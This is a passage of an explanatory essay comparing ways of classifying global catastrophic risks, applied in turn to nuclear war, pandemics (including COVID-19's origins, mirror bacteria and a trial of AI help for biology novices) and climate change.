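Some incidents fit more than one route. The Cuban missile crisis could have led to a deliberate attack, an accidental escalation or a launch after a false alarm, and Baum and colleagues treat these as separate scenarios. A launch by the submarine could have counted as either an unauthorised explosion or an act of war.

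### From soot to famine

Researchers who study the consequences of nuclear war begin much later in the pathway. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine*, modelled the food supply after six wars that would put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. They combined simulations of major crops and wild-caught fish with estimates of changes in livestock. Soot spreads around the world once it reaches the upper atmosphere, so countries far from the fighting would also lose sunlight.

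"Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop ..." (Xia et al., 2022) finds that a nuclear war that put more than 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere would cause mass food shortages in almost every country. Fish and livestock could not make up for the lost crops, and wasting less food would help only a little. The paper estimates that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

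On these estimates, even a regional war could kill about a quarter of humanity, well above the usual threshold for a global catastrophe. Neither figure amounts to extinction, since even the larger one could leave nearly 3 billion people alive, but a food model cannot be used to predict whether they would rebuild. The famine estimates therefore strongly support treating nuclear war as a possible global catastrophe, but they give much weaker support for the last step of either scenario described by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues.

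### How much soot would rise, and how high?

The main scientific dispute is about soot. *Extinction of the human species* notes that Reisner and colleagues expect a war to produce less soot and spread it less widely, with less severe results. The height the soot reaches matters as much as the quantity, because rain and other processes remove it from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but it can stay in the stratosphere for years.

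The US Congress asked for an independent review of this research, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The report traces how nuclear detonations could affect ecosystems and society through fires, smoke and changes in climate. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not match particular wars to particular outcomes, so its report neither confirms nor refutes the estimates of Xia and colleagues.

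The committee set out four wars for future studies to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 detonations. Some earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of warheads, more than the world now has, or assumed that a country would fire its entire arsenal. The committee thinks a country would more likely fire about half, because it would probably keep some weapons to defend itself against other countries.

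Even if researchers agreed on the number of warheads, they would still need to know what burns. Past city fires may be poor guides because building materials have changed. A blast can put out flames, but it can also leave smouldering rubble that starts larger fires. Nobody knows how well rubble burns compared with standing buildings, or how much firefighters could do. The mixture of black carbon and other organic particles in the smoke is also uncertain, and it affects how much sunlight the smoke absorbs and how high it rises.

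An error in estimating soot need not cause a proportional error in estimating sunlight. Once smoke is thick enough, adding more may block little additional light, so halving a very large soot estimate might barely change the predicted darkness, while halving a small one could change it much more.

The National Academies committee considers climate modelling relatively robust but knowledge of the fires, ecosystems and human behaviour much weaker. Research on global warming is only a limited guide to how ecosystems would react to sudden cooling. Uncertainty also accumulates from one step to the next. The committee recommends that several teams run their models with the same inputs to find out where disagreements arise. According to the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, committee members also want researchers to pay more attention to the range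 of possible outcomes and less to extreme cases.

None of this shows that the famine estimates are too high. The estimates may assume too much soot, but the committee's remit excluded radioactive fallout, and a breakdown of trade or government could kill people even if the remaining harvests were large enough to feed them.

### Between the first detonation and the soot

Many models of how nuclear wars start cover events only up to the first nuclear attack, while models of their effects assume a given number of detonations or amount of soot. Baum and colleagues explicitly leave severity out of their model. Neither kind of model estimates how likely a war is to grow from one detonation to hundreds.

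The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) treats escalation from conventional to nuclear war and from limited to all-out nuclear war as separate dangers. An earlier model by Martin Hellman, which Baum and colleagues describe, includes both steps for a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Hellman estimates a 6% chance each year of an event that could start such a crisis, and a 33% chance that the event does start one. He estimates a 10% to 50% chance that someone then uses a nuclear weapon, and the same range for the chance that this leads to full-scale war. Multiplying the four figures gives between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. The entire 25-fold range comes from the last two steps, for which there is no historical record.

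We also can't use the same probability of escalation for every route to nuclear war. A leader who responds to a false alarm believes a nuclear war has already begun, and may immediately order a large attack. A leader losing a conventional war might instead use a single weapon on the battlefield and wait for the enemy to back down. Inadvertent nuclear war could therefore be less likely than deliberate nuclear war and still account for more of the risk of nuclear winter.

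Published probabilities are hard to compare because some are for a nuclear war starting and others are for the number of people killed. Barrett and colleagues' median estimate for inadvertent nuclear war is 0.9% a year. If that rate stayed constant from 2022 to 2100, the chance of at least one such war would be 1 − e<sup>−0.009 × 78</sup>, or about 50%. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. They may have thought that false alarms were much less likely to start a war, that most nuclear wars would stay small, or that even a large one would produce too little soot to cause a global famine. Better records of false alarms would help assess only the first of these explanations.

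## Pandemics under each classification

The word "pandemic" refers to the spread of a disease after the triggering event, unlike "nuclear war", which refers to the triggering event itself. A pandemic's triggering event is an infection, often of a single person, and usually nobody notices it. Researchers can therefore follow a pandemic from its early weeks to its end without learning how it started.

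The outcomes of pandemics vary as widely as those of nuclear war. *For the Good of the Globe*, a paper on states' moral reasons to reduce biological risks, lists possible effects including societal collapse, totalitarian rule, and extreme levels of illness and death. Ord would class permanent societal collapse as unrecoverable collapse and permanent totalitarian rule as unrecoverable dystopia.

### Severity and loss of control

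The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security publishes first working definition* (2017) contains the full text of the first working definition of global catastrophic biological risks, written by Monica Schoch-Spana and colleagues. It covers events in which a biological agent could cause a "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments and the private sector together could not control. If unchecked, such an event would cause great suffering, loss of life, and sustained damage to governments, economies, international relations or security. The agent might emerge naturally, be engineered in a laboratory and escape, or be deliberately created and released.

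Most of this definition describes severity, though it sets no threshold for deaths. The clause about control describes the response. Whether people can control a disease depends on their vaccines, hospitals and willingness to cooperate, so the same virus might meet the definition in one decade but not the next. In a commentary on the definition, Megan Palmer and colleagues at Stanford pointed out that fragile public health systems could turn an otherwise manageable biological risk into a catastrophic one. Liu and colleagues would call that fragility a vulnerability.

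Marc Lipsitch of Harvard thought that if a single biological event killed 100 million people in the next 50 years, there was a good chance that nobody would recognise its size at the start. Officials therefore can't wait until a disease is clearly out of control to treat it as a possible catastrophe.

Other researchers define these risks by severity alone. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023) refers to biological events that could severely damage human civilisation and might threaten its long-term survival. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) sorts biological threats into six overlapping categories by death toll. The fifth, global catastrophic risk, starts at roughly 100 million deaths, and the sixth, existential risk, means extinction.

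Whether COVID-19 was a global catastrophe may depend on the classification. The World Health Organization estimates that it killed at least 20 million people. This is a fifth of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's threshold and about a fortieth of the more usual one, a tenth of humanity, so COVID-19 wasn't a global catastrophe by either standard. The answer is less clear under the 2017 definition. The disease reached almost every country despite efforts to stop it, and caused trillions of dollars of economic damage. But governments and companies developed vaccines within a year, which is some evidence that the disaster was not beyond their control.

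Deaths from the disease itself might also be only part of the total. *No Place to Hide?* describes how a severe pandemic could shut down health care, keep essential workers at home and disrupt farming and food distribution enough to cause famine. Arnscheidt and colleagues would call this amplification. Because of it, an estimate based only on the infection's death rate would be too low.

### Natural, accidental and deliberate origins

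Public health and security specialists commonly classify outbreaks as natural, accidental or deliberate. According to *The vital importance of a web of prevention for effective biosafety* (Novossiolova, Whitby and colleagues, 2021), each type has traditionally had its own preventive measures: public health for natural disease, laboratory safety for accidents, and security measures, including disarmament, for deliberate release.

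These three categories are coarser than the seven origins in the defence-layer scheme, which classes a terrorist attack with a pathogen as a malicious risk and a state's use of biological weapons in a major war as a conflict risk. International law also treats the two differently. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1975 bans states from developing or keeping biological weapons but doesn't explicitly mention terrorists. The UN Security Council addressed non-state groups in a separate resolution in 2004.

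Some risks fit none of the three. *For the Good of the Globe* lists extreme drug resistance in several pathogens at once as an example of biological catastrophe. Resistance evolves naturally, but doctors, patients and farmers speed its spread by overusing drugs. They don't intend this, and no laboratory accident is involved. It fits much better in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' commons class, which covers foreseen but unintended harm by many people.

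A pathogen's origin is also distinct from how it reached people, though the two are easy to confuse. The 2017 definition mentions engineered pathogens that escape from laboratories, but unmodified viruses stored there can escape too. The catalogue *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* includes both unmodified and enhanced pathogens, and lists laboratory accidents separately from incidents involving weapons.

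Even a pandemic classed as natural can still be partly within human control, because people choose to farm and trade wild animals, and those choices affect how often animal viruses infect humans. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues partly allow for this by saying that any account of how a natural risk came about must explain why human prevention failed.

These divisions can affect what people think about at work. In the interviews for *Four moral models of global health security*, some people who worked on natural outbreaks did not consider accidental or deliberate ones at all, though no interviewee denied that these were part of the subject.

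### Two pandemics with the same spread

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a pandemic in which terrorists release an engineered virus that eventually kills everyone. Its origin is malicious, it scales up by cascading from person to person, and it is a vector risk at the final stage because people carry it with them. An equally infectious and deadly natural virus would differ only in its origin. Avin and colleagues' table would put both viruses in the same cells, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that different policies might work best against each.

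| Measure | Natural outbreak | Laboratory accident | Deliberate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch for unusual illness in people | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Stockpile protective equipment and improve ventilation | Helps if the disease spreads through the air | Helps if the disease spreads through the air | Helps if the disease spreads through the air |
| Monitor disease in farmed and wild animals | Helps | Does little | Does little |
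| Train laboratory staff and inspect laboratories | Does little | Helps | Helps if it prevents theft |
| Control exports of pathogens and equipment | Does little | Does little | Helps |

The first two measures work whatever the pandemic's origin because they act on its spread. If infections double every five days, health officials who notice the outbreak 20 days sooner will face a sixteenth as many cases. Slowing the spread can do even more. At that rate, ten infections become about 10 million after 100 days, but if masks and clean air lengthen the doubling time to ten days, they become only about 10,000. Slowing the spread helps most if a vaccine or treatment is on its way, since otherwise it mainly delays the harm.

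For this reason the WHO advises countries to plan for deliberate releases within their existing public health systems instead of building separate ones, as Novossiolova and colleagues report. The advice is sensible, but a person who releases a pathogen on purpose can watch the response and try to defeat it, which a natural virus cannot do. If that person were trying to reach every survivor, the pandemic would also be an agency risk.

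Whether shared measures are the better investment depends partly on the outcome we want to avoid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this century has a 10% chance of a serious natural outbreak and a 2% chance of a serious deliberate one. If either kind of outbreak, once it occurs, has a 1 in 10 chance of becoming a global catastrophe, the combined chance of a global catastrophe is about 1.2%. Halving the chance that an outbreak becomes global would reduce this to 0.6%, while ending deliberate releases would reduce it only to 1%.

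Now suppose that a global catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction if it is natural and a 1 in 100 chance if it is deliberate, because someone designed the pathogen to be deadlier. The chance of extinction is then 1 in a million from natural outbreaks and 20 in a million from deliberate ones. Ending deliberate releases would remove about 95% of the extinction risk, while the shared measure would remove only half. The superforecasters' estimates in the 2022 tournament showed a milder version of this pattern. They thought natural pathogens were slightly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but engineered ones were more likely to cause extinction.

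### COVID-19: a known toll and a disputed origin

Countries reported more than 7 million COVID-19 deaths to the WHO between December 2019 and May 2023. An estimate based on excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number that would normally have occurred, is at least 20 million. It includes people who died without being tested or because hospitals were full. Most outcome schemes would classify the pandemic the same way under either figure, since both are far below a tenth of humanity.

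The origin is much less certain. In 2021 the WHO set up an advisory group of 27 scientists, whose findings appear in WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). The group considered four hypotheses:

- The virus passed naturally from animals to people, either directly or through another species
- A researcher caught it during fieldwork or through a failure of laboratory safety
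- Frozen products brought it to an animal market
- Scientists deliberately altered it in a laboratory, from which it then escaped

The group thought the available evidence best supported a natural origin in animals. It found no new evidence for the frozen-products hypothesis and no scientific evidence that favoured deliberate alteration over natural evolution. It could neither rule out nor prove a research-related accident.

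Much of the evidence for an animal origin comes from the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan. Many of the earliest known patients had been there or lived nearby. Swabs from some of the stalls contained both the virus and genetic material from animals that can catch it. But the first infection may have happened elsewhere, and the market may only have helped the virus spread. The closest known relatives of the virus, from bats in China and Laos, are too different to be its direct source, and nobody has identified an animal that carried it from bats to humans.

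The group did not have access to the raw data. WHO (2025) announced that China had not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, detailed information about animals in Wuhan's markets, or information on work and safety conditions in its laboratories. The missing information bears most directly on the accident hypothesis, so the lack of evidence for an accident counts less against that hypothesis than it would if investigators had been able to look.

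The experts have also disagreed. A joint WHO-China study in March 2021 called a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely", a stronger conclusion than the advisory group later reached. Three members of the group asked not to be listed as authors on the 2025 report, and a fourth resigned two weeks before its publication. In *COVID's origins*, a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, 23 of the 27 original members again said that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supported an animal origin, but that nobody could yet be certain when, where or how the virus reached people.

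The hypotheses also show why three origins are too few. If a researcher caught the virus from a bat in a cave, the virus would be natural, but the infection would be an accident at work. Protective clothing might have prevented that infection, but better laboratories would not have.

Knowing whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory accident or an animal would help governments decide how to divide their spending on prevention, though perhaps less than the intensity of the dispute suggests. Both laboratory accidents and infections from animals happened before 2019, and either could cause the next pandemic, whichever caused this one.

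### Mirror bacteria: a mechanism without an event

Researchers know the outcome of COVID-19 and are looking for its trigger. They have identified a possible pathway for mirror bacteria, although no trigger or outcome has occurred.

Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or right hand. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such bacteria, and that the organisms that normally limit bacterial numbers might fail to attack them. They thought the ability to make a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try to make one unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. At a conference in Paris in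 2025, scientists began to discuss which research to restrict, since some mirror-image molecules could be useful as medicines.

This warning could not have come from a record of past deaths. Mirror bacteria have killed nobody, but that would be true whether they were harmless or could kill everyone. With no past cases, the method that Barrett and colleagues used for nuclear launches would only return its starting assumption, an estimate of 1 in 2. An outcome scheme could name the result if the worst happened, but the reason to expect that result has to come from biology.

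The warning also changed how we should classify the risk. Before it, a laboratory that made a mirror bacterium without suspecting any danger would have created an unseen risk. If a laboratory made one today and let it escape by mistake, that would be an accident. If the bacteria then established themselves in soil and water around the world, they would be a ubiquity risk as well as a vector risk, and an isolated community might not be safe from them.

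The argument still rests on several untested steps, such as the assumption that mirror bacteria would grow well enough in nature to spread. If one step is wrong, there may be no danger at all, whereas an error in the death count of a past pandemic doesn't change the fact that people died. The case for restricting the research is that waiting to see whether the argument is right would risk the catastrophe it describes.

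### Who could start a pandemic?

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify a risk by how many people it takes to cause it, so a technology that helped beginners do expert work could greatly increase the number of people able to cause a pandemic without moving the risk to another class.

Many researchers worry that AI language models could do this in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that model parts of virus production. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

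Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was also too small to show whether AI helped, because far fewer people succeeded than Hong and colleagues had expected. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

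Other results were more favourable to AI. People who had it did better on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues decided afterwards to pool all the tasks, and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups nevertheless rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

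The trial is good evidence that high scores on written biology tests don't translate directly into success in the lab, but much weaker evidence about the most dangerous case. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, which made the trial easier than a real attempt. But they had only eight weeks, 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for analysis, and AI companies have since released more capable models. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

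They also measured ability, not intention. The rate of deliberate releases depends on how many people try and how often they succeed. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.4 and doubled the number of people who try, deliberate releases would become 2.8 times as common. A trial with paid volunteers can help estimate the change in the success rate, but not the change in how many people try.

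## Climate change under each classification

Climate change has no triggering event, unlike a nuclear war, which starts with an attack, or a pandemic, which starts with an infection. People have been adding greenhouse gases to the atmosphere for more than two centuries, and the damage builds up gradually. Whether we classify risks by outcome or by process affects how important climate change looks, more than it does for most risks.

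Under an outcome scheme, we ask how likely climate change is to end in extinction, unrecovered collapse or permanent dystopia. Most researchers who have tried to estimate this think direct extinction is very unlikely. Under a process scheme, we ask which systems climate change would damage, and there are many. Heat harms human bodies, drought harms crops, and rising seas flood ports and cities. Avin and colleagues left climate change out of their table, but it would probably have filled more cells than most of their scenarios.

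In the defence-layer scheme, climate change is usually a cascading risk. Its final stage would be a habitat risk if the environment could no longer support people, or a capability risk if they died out long after a collapse.

Some definitions combine cause and outcome. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* defines "climate collapse" as a steep decline, caused by human-made climate change, in a society's capacity to provide essentials such as food, housing and security. This is much broader than Ord's unrecoverable collapse because it includes collapses from which a society could recover. Someone could therefore consider climate collapse quite likely but an existential catastrophe very unlikely.

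### From a latent to a commons risk

When factory owners began burning coal on a large scale, nobody knew that it could warm the planet, so climate change was then a latent risk in the defence-layer scheme. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6 °C. But he expected the change to be slow and largely welcome, and did not foresee the harm.

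Regular measurements from 1958 showed that carbon dioxide was accumulating in the atmosphere. In 1988 a conference in Toronto declared that the ultimate consequences of climate change could be "second only to a global nuclear war", according to *Climate Endgame*. By then climate change was clearly a commons risk, foreseen but unintended. Governments adopted a UN climate convention in 1992, but global emissions were still rising three decades later.

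Some of the risk from climate change may still be latent. A 2019 modelling study suggested that very high levels of carbon dioxide could break up the low clouds that shade much of the ocean, adding about 8 °C of warming. Researchers don't know how many similar effects remain undiscovered.

The commons label also has critics. In 2021 Simon Beard and colleagues, several of them at CSER, pointed out that fossil fuel companies and a few other actors have strong incentives to do a great deal of harm. They also argued that countries can cut emissions without sacrificing their own interests, because cleaner air and better health can repay much of the cost. They cite estimates that the health costs of coal power in the United States are between 0.8 and 5.6 times the economic value it adds. If these are right, a country would often gain by closing its coal plants whatever other countries did, and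 the main obstacle would be the companies and workers who would lose from the closures.

### The case for a low estimate

Ord estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe within a century. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change* (2022), this estimate rests partly on unpublished research by John Halstead. That research looked at ways climate change might directly damage humanity's long-term potential. Halstead's book-length review, *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022), later gave lower figures.

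He first argues that cheaper clean technology and stronger policies have lowered expected emissions. He thinks the most likely warming under current policy is about 2.7 °C above pre-industrial levels, with about a 5% chance of 4 °C. He puts the chance of 6 °C well below 1%, whereas it once seemed to be above 10%. Even if people burned all recoverable fossil fuels, which he considers hard to imagine, the most likely warming would be 7 °C.

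The most plausible direct route to extinction would be a runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming feeds on itself until the planet is uninhabitable. Halstead reports that, in models, this takes at least 3,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with about 415 when he wrote, and that recoverable fossil fuels could not produce that much. The Earth has also been as much as 17 °C hotter several times without a runaway effect that ended life. Halstead built several models of the direct risk and struggled to get the probability of extinction above 1 in 100,000 over all time.

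The economic evidence supports the same conclusion. Models that add up the damage to farming, health, coasts and other sectors suggest that 4 °C of warming would reduce world output by around 5%, while income per person is likely to rise by several hundred per cent this century. Other models estimate losses of about 25%, though Halstead trusts them less. Even with a 25% loss, people would on average be more than twice as rich as today if incomes would otherwise have tripled.

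Halstead warns that a significant fraction of people in poorer countries may end up worse off than they are now, which an average would not show. He also acknowledges that the models leave out tipping points and conflict. The omission of conflict matters more to the dispute, because a war could do far more damage than the lost harvest that contributed to it.

Halstead therefore estimates the indirect risk separately. He thinks the most plausible route is that damage to farms leads to civil conflict, and then to war between states. His best guess is that indirect effects have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and he struggles to get the figure above 1 in 1,000. On this view, climate change is mainly a risk factor, and a rather weak one. Better relations between China and the United States would do more to prevent a great-power war than lower emissions would.

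His best guess may understate his uncertainty. If he gave a 95% chance that the true figure was 1 in 100,000 and a 5% chance that it was 1 in 1,000, the average would be about 1 in 17,000. That is six times his best guess, but still far below Ord's estimates for AI or engineered pandemics.

Halstead does not want the world to spend less on climate change, but he argues that an extra pound or hour would do more good if spent on more neglected risks.

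### The case for indirect routes

Beard and colleagues compare research on catastrophic climate change with research on nuclear war in the early 1980s. An estimate based only on deaths from blast and radiation would have left out nuclear winter and the famine it could cause. They argue that climate models could have a similar gap because they work best in conditions close to today's, mainly cover direct effects, and account too little for how people would react.

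This is a strong argument against treating a low estimate of direct damage as an estimate of the total, but much weaker evidence that the total is high. The nuclear winter researchers proposed a mechanism that other scientists could test, whereas Beard and colleagues concede that nobody has yet described a clear and credible mechanism by which climate change would cause a global catastrophe.

Their candidate is a "global systems death spiral". Climate change damages ecosystems, which reduces soil fertility and pollination and so harms the food supply. Hunger then weakens governments and makes conflict more likely. Weakened governments stop protecting forests and fisheries, so the ecosystems decline further. There is some evidence for the last step, since political instability is already one of the most significant drivers of biodiversity loss. It is unclear whether the loop is strong enough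 to keep going. If each round did half as much damage as the one before, the loop would make things worse for a while and then die away.

*Climate Endgame*, written by Luke Kemp and ten co-authors, gives four reasons for concern:

- Changes in climate contributed to the collapse of earlier societies and to all five of the great mass extinctions
- Climate change could directly trigger other disasters, such as wars and epidemics
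- Several moderate stresses could combine and bring down many systems at once
- A hotter world could prevent people from recovering after some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war

The historical evidence, like the regional collapses that Liu and colleagues cite, is hard to apply to today's connected world. The fourth reason is more persuasive, and the two sides largely agree on it, since Halstead also thinks extreme warming would make it harder to rebuild civilisation. This effect matters only if another catastrophe happens, so any estimate of the risk from climate change alone will leave it out.

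The two sides' temperature projections also overlap. *Climate Endgame* cites a range of 2.1 to 3.9 °C by 2100 on the current trajectory, which includes Halstead's 2.7 °C. It gives more weight to the upper end, partly because there is an 18% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually cause more than 4.5 °C of warming.

A bigger difference is that the two sides are trying to estimate different outcomes, so both could be right. Halstead's figures are for extinction and existential catastrophe. *Climate Endgame* also covers the deaths of 10% of humanity, which it calls "global decimation", and of 25%, which it calls a global catastrophe. A famine that killed two billion people would be a global catastrophe by this definition, but Halstead would count it only if humanity never recovered.

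*Climate Endgame* makes little distinction between a direct risk and a risk factor. It defines a "threat" as any plausible and significant contributor to the total risk, whether it kills people itself or makes something else more likely to kill them. This avoids an argument about labels but leaves open how large a contribution must be to count as significant.

### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response

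The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, analyses risk in terms of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. The disaster studies that Liu and colleagues draw on use the same first three terms. The IPCC added response in its sixth assessment because responses to climate change can also create risks.

In a heatwave, for example, the hazard is the heat and the exposed people are those who live or work in it. Old age and poor housing make them more vulnerable. Responses can reduce the harm, as when the city opens cool public buildings, or increase it, as when so many people turn on air conditioners that the electricity fails.

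Keeping these parts separate prevents the common mistake of treating the number of people exposed as the number who would die. The IPCC reports that between half and three-quarters of the world's population could be exposed to life-threatening heat and humidity by the end of the century. Most of those people would survive if they had shade, water and somewhere cool to sleep, so a researcher estimating deaths has to know how many would lack them.

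The IPCC also rates five "reasons for concern", including extreme weather and large, abrupt changes in the climate system. As *Climate Endgame* notes, the IPCC now rates all five as "high" or "very high" risk for warming of 2 to 3 °C. These ratings are expert judgements about the severity of several kinds of harm, so we can't convert "very high" into a probability of global catastrophe.

### From a failed harvest to the next disaster

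The indirect argument is most developed for the food system. In the pathway researchers most often describe, warming causes harvests to fail in several major farming regions in the same year. Governments ban exports to protect their own people, and world prices rise. People who can't afford food go hungry, leave home or fight, and their weakened governments then cope badly with the next shock.

Richards, Lupton and Allwood (2021), in *Re-framing the threat of global warming*, looked through about 3,000 publications to find out how much evidence supports a pathway of this kind. They kept 41 that used data from 1990 onwards to study climate change, food insecurity and one of three signs of societal collapse. Twenty of these dealt with deaths in conflict, 12 with emigration and 9 with starvation. Richards and colleagues drew a causal diagram for each study and merged the diagrams into one with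 39 variables and 105 links.

The table combines their results with other evidence.

| Link | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Warming makes harvests fail together | Crop models | How far farmers and plant breeders will adapt |
| Governments ban exports | Past food crises | How governments would react to a much larger shortage |
| Bans raise prices | Past food crises | How high prices would go if stores ran out |
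| Hunger leads to death, migration or conflict | Most of the 41 studies | A threshold for migration or conflict |
| A weakened country copes badly with the next shock | Local disasters | Measurements on a global scale |

For the first link, *Climate Endgame* cites a study of the four leading maize regions. It found that the chance of losing more than 10% of production in a given year rises from 7% at 2 °C of warming to 86% at 4 °C. At 7% a year, the chance of at least one such loss in a decade is about 50% if the years are independent. However, the study assumed that breeders would not make maize more tolerant of heat. Farmers would also come to expect a loss that happens in 86% of years, and many would plant something else.

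The 4 °C figure is also for a level of warming that Halstead thinks has only about a 5% chance of happening under current policy. He cites projections in which people on average eat more than they do today even at 4 °C, because farming keeps improving. But a single year could be much worse than the average over many years. A 2025 paper in *Nature* also supports some concern about the long run. Andrew Hultgren and colleagues estimated that each degree of warming would cut global crop production by about 120 kilocalories per person per day, even after farmers adapted.

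The rice crisis of 2007–08 is good evidence for the next two links. India, Vietnam and other exporters restricted sales, and the world price roughly tripled within months, although the rice harvest had not failed. Export bans can therefore cause a price shock almost by themselves. The crisis did not come close to a global catastrophe, partly because there was enough rice.

Among the studies that Richards and colleagues found on the later links, those on conflict mostly analyse existing datasets, while those on starvation and emigration rely mainly on interviews and surveys. We know roughly how little food a person can survive on, but nobody has found a threshold at which hungry people start to leave or fight. Beard and colleagues add that the statistical evidence on conflict is mixed. Extreme weather seems to have more effect on violence than gradual warming does, and the effect is clearer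 for small conflicts than for wars between countries, so the evidence gives less support to pathways that depend on a great-power war.

The last link is easy to see locally. A cyclone that destroys power lines leaves people much less able to survive a heatwave the following week. It is much harder to study whether a food crisis would weaken the global response to another threat, such as a pandemic.

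None of the 41 studies connected starvation, conflict or emigration to societal collapse. Richards and colleagues expected this, because no modern society has collapsed in the way the historical ones did. The thickness of each line in their diagram shows how many studies support that link, not how strong the effect is.

### Tipping points and planetary boundaries

Most of this pathway assumes that damage increases fairly smoothly with temperature. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change sustains itself and may be irreversible. Models suggest, for example, that about 2 °C of warming could commit the West Antarctic ice sheet to a loss that would not reverse even if temperatures fell back to today's.

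Halstead takes several of these seriously. A collapse of the Atlantic current that carries warm water north would probably weaken the monsoons in India and West Africa. The modelled chance of a collapse is 1% to 5% for 4 °C of warming, which he thinks is probably too low. The loss of cloud cover could kill hundreds of millions of people, but it would require about 1,200 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and he finds it difficult to imagine emissions high enough to reach that level.

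The Global Tipping Points Report, published in October 2025 by an international team led from the University of Exeter, concluded that warm-water coral reefs were already passing their tipping point. Its central estimate for the threshold was 1.2 °C of warming, which the world has already exceeded. This is the clearest sign so far that tipping points are a present concern. It also shows that passing one need not be a global catastrophe, although it may be a disaster for the many people who depend on reefs for food and work.

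A month earlier, the Planetary Health Check from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research found that people had crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries, most recently the one for ocean acidification. Most of these boundaries mark the limits of conditions during the roughly 12,000 years in which farming and cities developed. Crossing one takes us outside the range in which we know that civilisation can prosper, but as Beard and colleagues acknowledge, we can infer little from the boundaries alone about what would happen to societies. Critics think some of the limits are arbitrary, and point out that many countries cleared most of their original ecosystems centuries ago without collapsing.

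Both assessments improve our understanding of the first part of the pathway, which is how the Earth may change and how soon. They provide very little information about whether governments would ban exports or people would go to war.

### What a long chain needs

A six-step pathway can sound convincing because each step is plausible, even when the whole pathway is unlikely. "Plausible" covers a wide range of probabilities. If each step has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all six happen is 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or 26%. At 50% it is about 1.6%, and at 20% about 1 in 16,000. Without probabilities, a reader can't tell which of these chains a writer has in mind.

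As with the collapses that involved war or crop failure, we have to leave out the disasters that would have happened anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a great-power war this century is 20% without further warming and 21% with it, and that 1 in 50 such wars would cause an existential catastrophe. Warming then adds 0.01 × 0.02, or 1 in 5,000, to the risk of existential catastrophe. If we blamed climate change for every war in the warmer world, we would get 0.21 × 0.02, or about 1 in 240.

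Sceptics also object that the same reasoning from cascades applies to many other problems that put stress on societies, such as antibiotic resistance and badly priced water. If moderate stresses could easily cause a global collapse, the total risk would be enormous, and it would be hard to explain why the droughts and floods of the 1920s, when people were much poorer, did not cause one.

The absence of a global cascade so far is only weak evidence against a modest probability of one, because the world economy has been tightly connected for only a few decades. If the chance of a cascade were 5% a century, the chance of seeing one in 40 years would be about 2%. But someone who thinks a cascade is likely still has to explain why the shocks since 2000 did not cause one.

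Multiplying probabilities along a single chain of events can also make the risk look too small, because a disaster might reach the same end by many routes. The diagram by Richards and colleagues contains about 32,000 feedback loops, too many for anyone to estimate a probability for each. *Climate Endgame* suggests adapting complex models of past crises and testing them with standard disaster scenarios, which might give rough probabilities for the most important routes.

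It also suggests the minimax rule, which ranks policies by their worst outcomes without using probabilities. That suits a problem with so much uncertainty, but it gives long chains more influence, because anyone who can imagine one more plausible step can change which policy looks worst.

According to *Climate Endgame*, spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet might typically have better results than the warming it offset, but the worst result could be worse. That result is termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if the spraying stopped. Someone who followed the minimax rule might reject the idea for that reason alone. To weigh the likely benefit against the danger, a government would need to know how likely the spraying is to stop, which depends on wars, budgets and elections over many decades.

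## Artificial intelligence under each classification

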